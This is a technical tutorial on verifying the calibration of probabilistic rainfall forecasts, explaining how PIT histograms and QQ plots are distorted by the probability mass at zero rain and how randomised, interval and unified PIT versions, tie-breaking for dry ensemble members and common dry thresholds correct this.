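# Checking the calibration of probabilistic rainfall forecasts with PIT histograms and QQ plots

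## Rainfall forecasts as distributions, and what calibration means

A probabilistic rainfall forecast assigns probabilities to all the amounts of rain that might fall at a place over a set period, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a single amount. If the forecast chance of more than 20 mm is 10%, neither a downpour nor a dry day proves it wrong. Only a long record of forecasts and observations can show whether the probabilities are right. Meteorologists call the comparison of forecasts with observations verification. Two of its standard diagrams are the histogram of the probability integral transform (PIT) and the quantile-quantile (QQ) plot, and both start from the forecast's cumulative distribution function.

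### The predictive CDF and its jump at zero

The predictive cumulative distribution function (CDF), written F, gives for each amount y the forecast probability of at most y millimetres. Take a forecast for tomorrow with a 60% chance of no rain at all. The remaining 40% is the chance of exceeding zero, and suppose that the chance of exceeding an amount halves with every further 4 mm. Then

F(y) = 1 − 0.4 × 2^(−y/4) for y ≥ 0, and F(y) = 0 for y < 0,

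so that F(0) = 0.6, F(4) = 0.8, F(8) = 0.9 and F(12) = 0.95. On paper, with rainfall along the bottom and probability up the side, the curve lies flat at 0 for negative amounts (which cannot occur), goes straight up to 0.6 at zero, and from there climbs ever more slowly towards 1. The height of the jump is the zero mass, p = F(0). A temperature forecast usually has no such jump. Its curve rises without a break and takes every value between 0 and 1, whereas no amount of rain has an F value strictly between 0 and 0.6 under this forecast.

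Any other probability statement follows from the curve. The chance of more than 8 mm is 1 − 0.9, or 10%. The 80% quantile, the amount that rainfall has an 80% chance of not exceeding, is 4 mm. Scheuerer (2013), in *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, notes that a full CDF is convenient because prediction intervals and threshold probabilities all come from one curve and are therefore consistent with one another. According to the same paper, a rainfall distribution must exclude negative amounts, allow a positive probability of exactly zero, and have a positive skew, meaning a long tail towards heavy rain.

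### Ensembles, censored forecasts and two-part forecasts

Most rainfall distributions start from an ensemble, a set of runs of a numerical weather model that differ in their starting conditions or in how they represent the atmosphere. Counting each member equally turns the ensemble into a crude distribution. For example, five members with 0, 0, 0, 2 and 7 mm give a CDF that jumps to 0.6 at zero, to 0.8 at 2 mm and to 1 at 7 mm. The zero mass is the share of dry members, and it can reach 1. Gross and Möller (2024), in *The Zero Degree of Freedom Non-Central Chi Squared Distribution for Ensemble Postprocessing*, used 50-member forecasts for 12 German stations, and in about 12% of their cases all 50 members were dry, which with equal weights means a zero probability of rain.

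Raw ensembles also tend to have biases and the wrong spread, so forecasters usually postprocess them statistically, using past forecasts and observations to turn the members into a smoother distribution. Scheuerer's method, for instance, makes the location of the distribution depend on the ensemble mean and the share of dry members, and its width on the average difference between members. It estimates the coefficients from the preceding 30 days of data.

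Censoring is one way to give a smooth distribution a probability mass at zero. The forecaster takes a continuous distribution that extends below zero and moves all its probability below zero to zero itself. Scheuerer and Hamill (2015), in *Statistical Postprocessing of Ensemble Precipitation Forecasts by Fitting Censored, Shifted Gamma Distributions*, do this with the gamma distribution, a skewed family for positive quantities. Since a gamma variable is never negative, they first shift the distribution to the left. The example forecast is a special case that starts from an exponential distribution (a gamma with shape 1) whose tail halves every 4 mm. Shifting it left by about 5.3 mm puts 60% of its probability below zero, which censoring then moves to zero.

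Two other censored families are common. Scheuerer censors the generalised extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavy right tail, so the rainfall amounts don't need to be transformed first. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026), for example, still uses it as a postprocessing method. Extended logistic regression in effect fits a censored logistic distribution, as Scheuerer and Hamill point out, commonly to power-transformed amounts.

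A two-part forecast has one model for whether it rains and another for how much falls if it does. If H is the CDF of the positive amounts, then

F(y) = p + (1 − p) H(y) for y ≥ 0.

Scheuerer and Hamill cite the Bayesian model averaging method of Sloughter and colleagues (2007), which models whether it rains separately and uses gamma distributions for the positive amounts.

| Form of forecast | Where the zero mass p comes from |
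|---|---|
| Censored logistic, location m, scale s | 1 / (1 + e^(m/s)) |
| Censored shifted gamma, shape k, scale θ, shift δ < 0 | the CDF of a gamma with shape k and scale 1, at −δ/θ |
| Censored GEV, location μ, scale σ, shape ξ ≠ 0 | exp(−(1 − ξμ/σ)^(−1/ξ)), where the bracket is positive |
| Two-part | a separate model for dry or wet |
| Ensemble | dry members divided by all members |

Gross and Möller propose another distribution, which has a point mass at zero by construction, without censoring or a separate model for rainfall occurrence.

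Censored forecasts link p and the rainfall amounts more tightly than two-part forecasts do. For example, a censored logistic forecast with location 4 mm and scale 2 mm gives a 12% chance of no rain and a 2% chance of more than 12 mm. Doubling the scale raises these to 27% and 12%. Scheuerer and Hamill consider this sensible, because greater uncertainty about a modest expected amount should raise the chance of no rain as well as the chance of a lot. But a badly chosen scale also makes both probabilities wrong, whereas a two-part forecast can have the right dry probability and the wrong amounts, or the reverse.

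Different constructions can produce the same curve, however. The example forecast is both a censored shifted exponential and a two-part forecast with p = 0.6 and exponential amounts. A check that uses only F and the observation gives the same result under either description.

### Calibration and sharpness

Calibration, which meteorologists also call reliability, is the statistical agreement between forecast distributions and observations. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017), in *Verification*, define a forecast as calibrated if one cannot tell the observation from a random draw from the forecast distribution. Sharpness is the concentration of the forecast distributions and does not depend on the observations. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

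A forecaster who issues a station's long-run rainfall distribution every day, whatever the weather maps show, can be calibrated and still be of little use to anyone deciding about tomorrow. In a simulation with normally distributed outcomes, Gneiting and colleagues compared such a climatological forecaster with an ideal one who knew the current state of the atmosphere. Both forecasters' 90% prediction intervals contained close to 90% of the outcomes, but their average widths were 4.65 for the climatological forecaster and 3.29 for the ideal one.

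"Agreement" can mean several things, and the differences affect what a diagram can show. Forecasts are auto-calibrated if, among all cases with the same forecast, the outcomes follow that forecast distribution. Of the days with the example forecast, 60% should be dry, 20% should have some rain but no more than 4 mm, 10% between 4 and 8 mm, and 10% more than 8 mm. Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Combining Predictive Distributions*, credit the idea to Tsyplakov. Auto-calibration is probably what most people mean when they ask whether a forecast's probabilities are right, but it is very difficult to check for anything more complex than a yes-or-no event, as Resin, Yang and Gneiting (2026) stress in *Hierarchies of Calibration*. Two days seldom have exactly the same rainfall forecast curve, so there may be only one outcome to compare with each curve.

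Marginal calibration requires the average of the forecast distributions to equal the overall distribution of the observations. If the forecast probabilities of no rain average 0.6 over a year, then 60% of the days should be dry, and the same must hold for at most 5 mm, at most 10 mm and every other amount. Gneiting and colleagues describe this as equality between the forecast climate and the actual climate. Checking it requires only averages, but averaging discards the pairing of forecasts with days, so the check cannot show whether the forecasts gave high chances of rain on the days when it rained.

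### The probability integral transform

The PIT is the value of the predictive CDF at the observation, F(y), so it records where each observation fell in its own forecast distribution. If 4 mm falls under the example forecast, the PIT is 0.8. If the forecast for a day of scattered thunderstorms has the same probability of no rain but a tail that halves only every 20 mm, a fall of 20 mm also has a PIT of 0.8. Both amounts were moderately high relative to their forecasts, and the PIT puts them on a common scale.

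What makes the scale useful is a short piece of algebra. Suppose that F is continuous and strictly increasing, and that the observation Y really does have the distribution F. Write F⁻¹(u) for the amount at which F reaches u. Then for every u between 0 and 1,

P(F(Y) ≤ u) = P(Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)), because F is increasing,

= F(F⁻¹(u)), because Y has the distribution F,

= u, because F takes the value u at F⁻¹(u).

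A quantity whose chance of being at most u is exactly u, for every u between 0 and 1, has a uniform distribution on that interval. In the long run, a tenth of its values fall below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on. This result does not depend on the shape of F, so one can pool PIT values from drizzle and thunderstorms, from January and July, and still expect a uniform distribution if every forecast was correct.

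For rainfall, the last line of the algebra fails when u is below p, because no amount has F equal to u. The randomised PIT fixes this by giving each dry observation a PIT value drawn uniformly at random between 0 and p. Probabilistic calibration requires the randomised PIT to be uniform over all forecast cases together. For example, in a wet season when every forecast gives at least a 10% chance of rain, rainfall should exceed that day's 90% quantile on one day in ten, whether the quantile is 8 mm or 40 mm. According to *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021), auto-calibration implies both probabilistic and marginal calibration, but neither of these implies the other.

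The transform is older than its use on forecasts. The literature usually cites Rosenblatt (1952), though Gneiting and colleagues trace it back at least to Pearson (1933). They credit the proposal to judge forecasts by it to Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, and to the econometricians Diebold, Gunther and Tay, in *Evaluating Density Forecasts*, a 1997 working paper published in a journal in 1998. Dawid's principle was that an assessment should depend only on the pairs of forecasts and outcomes, regardless of how the forecasts were made.

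Diebold and colleagues proved that correct one-step-ahead forecasts yield PIT values that are independent as well as uniform, even when the true distribution changes from one period to the next. They also argued for looking at a histogram before running a significance test, because a test may reject forecasts without showing what is wrong with them. Gneiting and colleagues later distinguished probabilistic from marginal calibration and considered both alongside sharpness. Their theory assumed continuous distributions. Gneiting and Ranjan extended the definitions to distributions with jumps, giving rainfall forecasts as an example.

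### What the two diagrams display

A PIT histogram divides the range from 0 to 1 into bins of equal width and shows the share of PIT values in each. If the forecasts are probabilistically calibrated, the bars have roughly equal height, so 1,000 forecast cases and ten bins would give about 100 values per bin. The counterpart for a raw ensemble is the rank histogram, which counts how often the observation takes each rank when sorted together with the ensemble members.

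A QQ plot shows each PIT value separately. The values are sorted and plotted against the quantiles expected of a uniform sample, so the 90th smallest of 99 values sits opposite 0.90. Calibrated forecasts give points close to the diagonal. Many analysts first convert both axes to the standard normal scale, where the converted PIT value is called a quantile residual. The conversion spreads out the tails, as topmodels' *graphical evaluation methodology* explains. PIT values of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009 and share the last bar of a ten-bin histogram, but on the normal scale they become 2.33 and 3.09, far enough apart to distinguish an unusually wet day from an extreme one.

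## Computing PIT values when zero rain has positive probability

To draw either diagram, an analyst first turns each pair of forecast and observation into a PIT value. The plain PIT is F(y), the forecast distribution function evaluated at the observed rainfall. It gives every dry day the value p, the forecast probability of zero rain, so the histogram is not flat even if every forecast was perfect. Both the randomised PIT and an interval version that needs no random draws correct this.

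### Why the plain PIT fails for a perfect forecast

Suppose that a forecaster issues the example forecast every day (p = 0.6, with a tail that halves every 4 mm) and that rainfall really follows that distribution. Then 60% of the days are dry, and each has a plain PIT of exactly 0.6. The values for the wet days are spread evenly from 0.6 to 1. The histogram is therefore empty below 0.6 and has a spike at 0.6 that holds 60% of the cases. It matches the flat histogram expected of a calibrated forecast only above the spike.

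In practice p changes from day to day, so the spike spreads out and the fault is harder to recognise. Yang (2024), in *Diagnostics for Regression Models with Semicontinuous Outcomes*, derived the distribution of plain PIT values when every forecast is right. Semicontinuous outcomes, such as insurance claims, medical spending and rainfall, are zero with positive probability and otherwise vary continuously above zero. Let H(s) be the probability that a plain PIT value is at most s, for s between 0 and 1. (This H is not the CDF of positive amounts in a two-part forecast.) Consider all the days with one particular forecast F.

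- If p is greater than s, no observation can have F(y) ≤ s, because F is at least p for every possible amount of rain. The probability is 0.
- If p is at most s, then F(y) ≤ s whenever the rainfall does not exceed the amount at which F reaches s. Since the forecast is right, this happens with probability s.

Each forecast contributes either 0 or s, and averaging over all the forecasts gives

H(s) = s × (share of cases with p ≤ s).

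A uniform distribution would have H(s) = s. The share in the formula cannot exceed 1, so H(s) cannot exceed s, and the plain PIT values of perfect forecasts can be too high on the whole but not too low. For example, if half the forecasts have p = 0.2 and the other half have p = 0.7, then H(0.5) = 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so only 25% of the values lie in the lower half of the histogram.

How far the error extends across the histogram depends on the climate. When s is at least the largest p in the record, the share is 1 and H(s) is correct. In a wet season when p never exceeds 0.3, the plain histogram is therefore correct from 0.3 upwards. In a dry region where many forecasts have p above 0.9, the error reaches the last bar.

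Yang also demonstrated the failure with data simulated from a Tweedie model, in which each outcome is the sum of a random number of gamma-distributed amounts. The plain PIT values (which statisticians call Cox–Snell residuals) and two other standard kinds of residual departed clearly from the diagonal of a QQ plot, even though the fitted model was correct.

### The clipped-normal demonstration

*The Probability Integral Transform (PIT)*, a tutorial for the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's Python package scores, contains an example that can be used to check the formula. It simulates rainfall with a normal distribution clipped at zero. For each of 10,000 time steps, the example draws a mean μ from the standard normal distribution. It then draws the outcome from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation 1, and replaces any negative outcome with zero. Each forecast is exactly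 the clipped distribution that produced the outcome, so the forecasts are perfect.

The zero mass of each forecast is the probability that a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation 1 falls below zero. This is p = Φ(−μ), where Φ is the standard normal CDF. But −μ is itself a standard normal variable, so p is the PIT of a continuous variable under its own distribution, and it is uniform between 0 and 1. The share of cases with p ≤ s is then just s, which gives

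H(s) = s × s = s².

The top tenth of the histogram should hold 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, or 19%, of the cases. The tenths to its left should hold 17%, 15% and so on, down to 1% in the first. The tutorial's histogram does have about 19% in the top tenth. Half of that 19% consists of dry days on which the forecast chance of dry weather was above 90%. This shape is characteristic of forecasts that strongly tend to under-predict, so an analyst who interpreted it that way would add rain to forecasts that need no correction.

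### The randomised PIT

The randomised PIT of an observation y is

F(y−) + V × (F(y) − F(y−)),

where V is a random number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each case needs its own V, independent of the forecast and the observation. F(y−) is the left-hand limit of F at y, the value that F approaches as the amount rises towards y without reaching it. In other words, it is the forecast probability of strictly less than y.

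For zero rain, F(0−) = 0, because negative amounts have no probability, and F(0) = p, so the formula reduces to p × V, a random number between 0 and p. At a positive amount where F has no jump, F(y−) and F(y) are equal, so V drops out and the formula gives the plain PIT. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen credit the general formula to Gneiting and Ranjan. The formula also covers distributions with many jumps, such as raw ensembles, where members with tied values need extra care.

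The proof that this works for a forecast with one jump takes two lines. Suppose that the observation Y really has the distribution F, with probability p at zero and a continuous, strictly increasing curve above it. Write Z for the randomised PIT. If u is less than p, only dry days can have Z ≤ u, since wet days have values above p. Hence

P(Z ≤ u) = P(Y = 0) × P(pV ≤ u) = p × (u/p) = u.

If u is at least p, every dry day has Z ≤ u, and so do the wet days with no more rain than F⁻¹(u), the amount at which F reaches u:

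P(Z ≤ u) = P(Y = 0) + P(0 < Y ≤ F⁻¹(u)) = p + (u − p) = u.

Z is uniform for any value of p, so we can pool cases with different values of p. But the random draw does not guarantee a flat histogram. If the true frequency of dry days were q instead of p, the first line would give u × q/p, and the histogram to the left of p would be too high if q > p and too low if q < p.

In the clipped-normal example, the wet days alone make a histogram that rises to the right, with 0.5% of all cases in the first tenth and 9.5% in the last. Spreading each dry day over the range from 0 to its own p produces the mirror image, so the two add up to 10% in every tenth. The tutorial's histogram becomes flat once the calculation includes the left-hand limits.

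Random draws of this kind were used for discrete outcomes in general before they were applied to rainfall forecasts, and Resin and colleagues cite work going back to Dunn and Smyth (1996). The usual reference for rainfall is *Probabilistic Quantitative Precipitation Forecasting Using Bayesian Model Averaging* (2007), in which Sloughter, Raftery and colleagues checked two-part forecasts of daily rainfall in the Pacific Northwest of North America and stated the rule for dry days.

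Hydrologists had the same problem with rivers that sometimes stop flowing. In *Multisite probabilistic forecasting of seasonal flows for streams with zero value occurrences*, Wang and Robertson (2011) extended a seasonal forecasting method to such rivers by treating zero flows as censored data, and tested it on the Burdekin catchment in northern Queensland. Hydrologists usually cite this paper for the pseudo-PIT, the random value that replaces F(y) when the observed flow is zero.

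### The interval PIT

A PIT histogram can be made without random numbers by spreading each dry day evenly over the interval from 0 to p, instead of placing it at one random point there. Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed this in 2009 for forecasts of counts, whose distribution functions jump at every whole number. The scores tutorial gives a version for any distribution with jumps, citing a 2022 report by Taggart for the mathematics. In this version, the PIT of a single case is a uniform distribution on the interval from F(y−) to F(y), which is a single point if F has no jump at y.

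For rainfall and a histogram with bins of equal width, the procedure is as follows.

1. Set the total for every bin to zero.
2. For each wet case, add 1 to the bin that contains F(y).
3. For each dry case, find the length of the overlap between each bin and the interval from 0 to p, divide it by p, and add the result to that bin. (If p = 0, add 1 to the first bin.)
4. When all the cases are in, divide each total by the number of cases.

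For a dry day with p = 0.35 and a histogram with ten bins, the first three bins lie wholly inside the interval from 0 to 0.35, so each receives 0.1/0.35 = 0.286. The fourth bin runs from 0.3 to 0.4, and only half of it overlaps the interval, so it receives 0.05/0.35 = 0.143. The other six receive nothing. The four contributions add up to 1, apart from rounding, so the dry day counts as much as a wet one.

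The table applies all three versions to six days. In every forecast, the probability of more than y mm of rain halves with each 4 mm increase in y, so F(y) = 1 − (1 − p) × 2^(−y/4). The random draws for the three dry days, from top to bottom, are V = 0.80, 0.25 and 0.50.

| Forecast p | Observed rain | Plain PIT | Randomised PIT | What the interval PIT adds to the histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
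| 0.10 | 4 mm | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 to the sixth tenth |
| 0.35 | 0 mm | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.286 to each of the first three tenths, 0.143 to the fourth |
| 0.35 | 4 mm | 0.675 | 0.675 | 1 to the seventh tenth |
| 0.60 | 0 mm | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.167 to each of the first six tenths |
| 0.60 | 12 mm | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1 to the last tenth |
| 0.90 | 0 mm | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.111 to each of the first nine tenths |

The last two rows show that the plain PIT can give nearly the same value to a surprising outcome and an expected one. It is 0.95 for a fall of 12 mm when the forecast gave a 5% chance of more than that, and 0.90 for a dry day when the forecast gave a 90% chance of dry weather. In the interval version, the three dry days together add 0.286 + 0.167 + 0.111, or about 0.56, to the first tenth of the PIT range, where the plain version has nothing.

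The same intervals can be used to draw a PIT diagram, which plots the cumulative distribution of the PIT values against the diagonal. The height of the curve at each point u is the average contribution from all cases. A dry case contributes u/p if u is at most p and 1 otherwise. A wet case contributes 0 if u is below F(y) and 1 otherwise.

If a user supplies values of F(y) without left-hand limits, the package treats the distributions as continuous and returns the plain PIT. It also accepts forecasts as CDF values at a list of rainfall amounts and interpolates linearly between them. The list must then include zero, with the left-hand limit of the CDF there, or the interpolation will turn the jump at zero into a slope. For observations above the largest amount on the list, the package sets F to 1 and issues a warning, so a list that stops too low can pile up cases at the right-hand edge of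 the histogram.

PIT functions written for count data can give wrong PIT values for rainfall. One in Quantargo's *Non-Randomized Version of the PIT Histogram (for Count Data)* uses F(y − 1) as the left-hand limit, which is correct for counts because no outcome lies between y − 1 and y. But with the example forecast, it would spread a fall of 4 mm over the interval from F(3) = 0.76 to F(4) = 0.80, even though F has no jump at 4 mm.

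### Random draws or intervals

Yang objects to random draws because they add noise to the data, so the same forecasts and observations can give different results on different runs. With new draws of 0.10, 0.90 and 0.30, the dry days in the table would have randomised PIT values of 0.035, 0.54 and 0.27 instead of 0.28, 0.15 and 0.45.

This matters less when there are more dry days. In a record of 200 days, all with p = 0.5, of which 100 were dry, each dry day has a one-in-five chance of landing in the first tenth of the histogram. That bar will hold 20 days on average, with a standard deviation of 4 from run to run (the square root of 100 × 0.2 × 0.8), so two runs on the same record can easily give bars of 16 and 24. If the record were a hundred times longer, the average would be 2,000 and the standard deviation 40, which is only 2% of the average.

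Yang's objection is therefore serious for short records. If the 200-day period were repeated with new weather, the number of days in the first bar would have a variance of 200 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18, and the random draws alone account for 16 of that. Nearly all the unevenness among the bars to the left of 0.5 would come from the random number generator and carry no information about the forecasts.

Fixing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator, lets other people reproduce the diagram exactly. The R function *pit*, described on RDocumentation, randomises at jumps of the CDF and accepts a seed, but does not set one by default. Even with a fixed seed, the draw is arbitrary, and an analyst who tries several seeds may be tempted to keep the one that gives the flattest histogram.

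Repeating the draw many times is more informative, because features that appear in only some runs are noise. The average of the histograms approaches the interval version as the number of runs grows, because the fraction of a dry day that the interval method adds to a bin is exactly the probability that p × V falls in that bin. There is therefore little reason to use random draws for a histogram. The R function *pit_histogram_sample* offers both methods for counts and uses the version without random draws by default.

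Averaging is less straightforward for significance tests. Baran and Nemoda (2015), in *Censored and shifted gamma distribution based EMOS model*, followed the rule of Sloughter and colleagues for dry days and then tested whether the PIT values were uniform. They reported mean p-values over 10,000 random samples of 2,500 values each. A p-value is the probability of a departure from uniformity at least as large as the observed one if the values were uniform. The mean describes a typical test result and depends little on any single sample. But it is not itself the p-value of a test, so rejecting uniformity when it falls below the customary 0.05 does not give a 5% chance of a false alarm.

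Intervals also have a drawback, since a dry day no longer has a single PIT value. In a time series of PIT values, each wet case appears as a point and each dry case as a vertical line from 0 to p. One cannot sort these lines for an ordinary QQ plot, convert them to quantile residuals, or calculate a simple correlation between one day's PIT and the next. Random draws remain the usual choice for these purposes, preferably repeated several times. Yang avoids random draws by applying the function H to the plain PIT values, which gives double PIT residuals.

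Another option is to leave the dry days undivided and use only the two ends of each interval. Resin and colleagues describe a condition called weak probabilistic calibration, which requires that, for every u, the share of cases with F(y) below u is at most u and the share with F(y−) at or below u is at least u. Checking it takes no random numbers, but the bounds can be loose. In the clipped-normal example at u = 0.5, the two shares are 25% and 62.5%. The first could rise to 50%, or the second fall to 50%, and the condition would still hold at that point. Failing the condition therefore shows that forecasts are miscalibrated, but some miscalibrated forecasts also pass.

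### Why the midpoint is not a substitute

Giving each dry day the midpoint of its interval, p/2, looks like a way to have single values without random draws. It even produces the right mean. If the forecast is correct, a share p of the days are dry and have the value p/2, while the wet days, a share 1 − p, have an average of (1 + p)/2. The overall mean is

p × p/2 + (1 − p) × (1 + p)/2 = 1/2,

as it should be for a uniform distribution. The distribution itself is wrong, though. With the example forecast every day, the midpoint rule merely moves the spike of dry days from 0.6 to 0.3 and leaves the rest of the range below 0.6 empty.

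The midpoint rule distorts the histogram even when p varies from day to day. Since p/2 cannot exceed 0.5, every dry day falls in the left half, and those with the highest p fall just below the middle. In the clipped-normal example, dry days with p between 0.8 and 1 make up 18% of all cases, and they all fall in the bin from 0.4 to 0.5. Wet days add another 4.5% to that bin, while the bin from 0.5 to 0.6 has no dry days.

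| Tenth of the histogram | Plain PIT | Midpoint | Interval PIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 2nd | 3% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 3rd | 5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| 4th | 7% | 17.5% | 10% |
| 5th | 9% | 22.5% | 10% |
| 6th | 11% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 7th | 13% | 6.5% | 10% |
| 8th | 15% | 7.5% | 10% |
| 9th | 17% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 10th | 19% | 9.5% | 10% |

These are the expected shares for perfect forecasts, and the randomised PIT has the same expected shares as the interval PIT. The midpoint values also have too small a variance, 1/16 in this example compared with 1/12 for a uniform distribution. An analyst who relied on the mean and variance would therefore conclude that the perfect forecasts were unbiased but too wide.

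## Handling ensembles, dry thresholds and rounded gauge readings

The PIT formulas require a forecast curve and an exact observation, and many rainfall checks have neither. A raw ensemble is a short list of numbers, often with many zeros. A rain gauge reports nothing below a minimum amount and records larger amounts in steps. The analyst has to decide how to treat the ensemble and the gauge readings before drawing a diagram, because a wrong choice can make perfect forecasts look biased or too narrow.

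### Ranks and tied zeros

The observation's rank is its position when it is sorted by amount together with the m ensemble members. The rank runs from 1 (below every member) to m + 1 (above every member). If the observation behaves like one more draw from the distribution that produced the members, the m + 1 values are interchangeable, so each rank has probability 1/(m + 1) and the rank histogram is flat.

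Equal values have no order, so zeros need an extra rule. If k members and the observation are all dry, the observation could take any of the first k + 1 places, and the usual practice is to draw its rank at random from 1 to k + 1. A more general formula covers ties at any amount:

rank = 1 + (number of members below the observation) + U,

where U is a random whole number between 0 and the number of members equal to the observation. Take the five members 0, 0, 0, 2 and 7 mm. A dry observation gets rank 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, an observation of 3 mm gets rank 5, and an observation of exactly 2 mm gets rank 4 or 5.

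Leaving out U gives every dry observation rank 1. In *RainAtlas*, Lemaire, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) warn that this produces an artificial L-shaped histogram, with one tall bar on the left and low bars everywhere else. Their dataset holds hourly rainfall on a 2 km grid for the United States, Europe and East Asia, and 83% to 97% of the grid cells in random samples from it are dry. They test models with eight-member ensembles, so there are nine ranks. Suppose that nine cells in ten are certain to be dry, the tenth is certain to be wet, and the ensemble is perfect. Without random tie-breaking, the first rank holds 91% of the cases (90% + 10%/9) and each of the others holds 1.1%, whereas with random tie-breaking every rank holds 11.1%. The artificial L-shape can easily be mistaken for a forecast bias, because a genuine one means that the whole ensemble gives too much rain.

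The rule for zeros also matters when PIT-like values are used to fit a forecast. Baran and Lerch (2017), in *Combining predictive distributions for statistical post-processing of ensemble forecasts*, combined two forecast distributions into one and found that the result substantially underestimated rainfall unless they randomised the values for dry days.

Random tie-breaking can make a bias look smaller than it is in dry climates. When the observation and all the members are dry, the observation is equally likely to be given any rank, so these cases add a flat, uninformative layer to the histogram. Suppose 90% of cases are completely dry, and in the other 10% the observation always lies below all eight members. The first rank then holds 20% of the cases and each of the others 10%. This looks like a moderate bias, although every member forecast too much rain in every case that wasn't completely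 dry.

Metzl, Kapsreiter and colleagues (2026), in *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation*, check 20-member radar forecasts pixel by pixel. They leave out a pixel if the observation and all the members are below 10 dBZ, a reflectivity which they convert to about 0.1 mm per hour. In the remaining pixels, they treat values below 10 dBZ as tied and break the ties at random.

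Dropping the cases in which the observation and every member are zero does not distort the histogram of a perfect ensemble, because the condition applies equally to the observation and the members. For example, suppose a perfect ensemble has one member, and the member and the observation are each dry with probability 1/2, independently of each other. Dropping the cases with two zeros leaves the observation with rank 1 in 3/8 of the original cases and rank 2 in another 3/8. If the analyst instead drops every case with a dry observation, the fractions are 1/8 and 3/8, so the perfect ensemble seems to forecast too little rain. Dropping the all-zero cases does make models harder to compare, because an ensemble that often has a stray wet member keeps more cases than one that does not, and the two histograms then describe different sets of days.

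### One scale for ensembles and full distributions

Ranks from ensembles of different sizes are not on the same scale, and a postprocessed forecast in the form of a CDF has no ranks. Vogel, Knippertz and colleagues (2017) compared both kinds of forecast, with ensembles of 15 to 52 members, in *Skill of global raw and postprocessed ensemble predictions of rainfall*. To do so, they defined a unified PIT. For a forecast CDF, it is the randomised PIT. For an ensemble of m members, it is a random number between (i − 1)/(m + 1) and i/(m + 1) if the observation has rank i and no ties, or between 0 and (k + 1)/(m + 1) if the observation is dry and so are k members.

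This divides the range from 0 to 1 into m + 1 equal slots, one for each rank, and picks a random point in the observation's slot. If all ranks are equally likely, the result is uniform. With m = 50 members, of which k = 30 are dry, a dry observation gets a uniform draw between 0 and 31/51, or 0.608. This upper limit is slightly higher than the share of dry members, 0.6, because the observation counts as one of the 51 interchangeable values. The difference is larger in small ensembles. With three dry members out of five, the upper limit is 4/6, or 0.667.

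The alternative is to treat the ensemble as a CDF that rises by 1/m at each member. The table compares the two methods for the ensemble with 50 members, 30 of them dry.

| Observation | Rank | Unified PIT | PIT from the step-shaped CDF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 to 31, at random | 0 to 0.608, at random | 0 to 0.600, at random |
| Wet, but below all 20 wet members | 31 | 0.588 to 0.608, at random | 0.600 |
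| Above 40 members, below 10 | 41 | 0.784 to 0.804, at random | 0.800 |
| Above all members | 51 | 0.980 to 1, at random | 1 |

The step-shaped CDF of an ensemble can make one end bin of the PIT histogram too tall, even when the ensemble is perfect. Suppose such an ensemble has ten members and there are no ties. The PIT then takes one of eleven equally likely values (0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1), but the histogram has ten bins. If each bin includes its right-hand edge, both 0 and 0.1 fall in the first bin, which therefore holds 2/11 of the cases, or 18%, while every other bin holds 9%. If the bins include their left-hand edges instead, the surplus moves to the last bin.

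The scores tutorial shows a milder case, with 100 members and 20 bins, where the first bin should hold 6/101 of the cases and each of the others 5/101. It suggests using the package's rank histogram function to avoid the artefact, although the PIT functions offer more summary statistics. QQ plots on the normal scale have a further problem, because a PIT of exactly 0 or 1 converts to minus or plus infinity.

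Still, the surplus in the end bin partly reflects a real error in the forecast probabilities. Even if the members are perfect random draws, the share of members predicting an outcome is only an estimate of its probability. When all 50 members are dry, the step-shaped CDF gives no chance of rain, yet it will rain on some of those days. A flat histogram of the unified PIT supports the claim that the members behave like the observation, but it does not justify telling the public that the chance of rain is zero. The unified PIT is the fairer choice for judging the ensemble system itself.

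### A common dry threshold

"Dry" has to mean the same thing for the forecast and the observation. The usual automatic gauge counts how many times a small bucket fills and tips. Marcen-Gutierrez, Castillo-Mateo and colleagues (2026), in *Double zero-inflated spatio-temporal modeling of daily precipitation under detection thresholds*, studied 70 such gauges in and around the Ebro basin in Spain, where one tip stands for 0.1 or 0.2 mm. Smaller amounts enter the record as zero. With a 0.2 mm threshold, they estimate that light rain accounted for 30–45% of the zeros recorded in spring in the north-west of the region, and 15–24% in the centre and east.

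Those percentages depend on the model, because no gauge in the study recorded anything between zero and its threshold. The estimates extend a gamma distribution, fitted to larger amounts, into a range without data. The fitted gamma has a shape parameter of about 1/3, which makes very small amounts very common. But even half those percentages would be enough to distort a histogram.

Suppose a forecaster issues the same forecast every day, with F(0) = 0.50 and F(0.2 mm) = 0.58, and the rain that falls follows this distribution exactly. The gauge reports less than 0.2 mm as zero, so it records 58% of the days as dry. An analyst who uses p = 0.50 spreads those days evenly over the range from 0 to 0.50. If a flat histogram has height 1, this one has height 1.16 from 0 to 0.50, 0 from 0.50 to 0.58, and 1 above 0.58.

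| PIT range | Share of cases | Height with p = 0.50 | Height with p = 0.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | 58% with p = 0.50, 50% with p = 0.58 | 0.58/0.50 = 1.16 | 1 |
| 0.50 to 0.58 | none with p = 0.50, 8% with p = 0.58 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.58 to 1 | 42% with either | 1 | 1 |

In a histogram with ten bins, the first five hold 11.6% each, the sixth holds only 2%, and the last four hold 10% each. The obvious interpretation is that the forecasts predict rain too often. If p varies from day to day, the gap at the sixth bin partly fills in.

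The remedy is to apply the gauge's rule to the forecast by choosing a threshold c, setting every observation below c to zero, and replacing p with the forecast probability of rainfall below c. Nothing changes above c. In the example, p becomes 0.58 and the histogram is flat.

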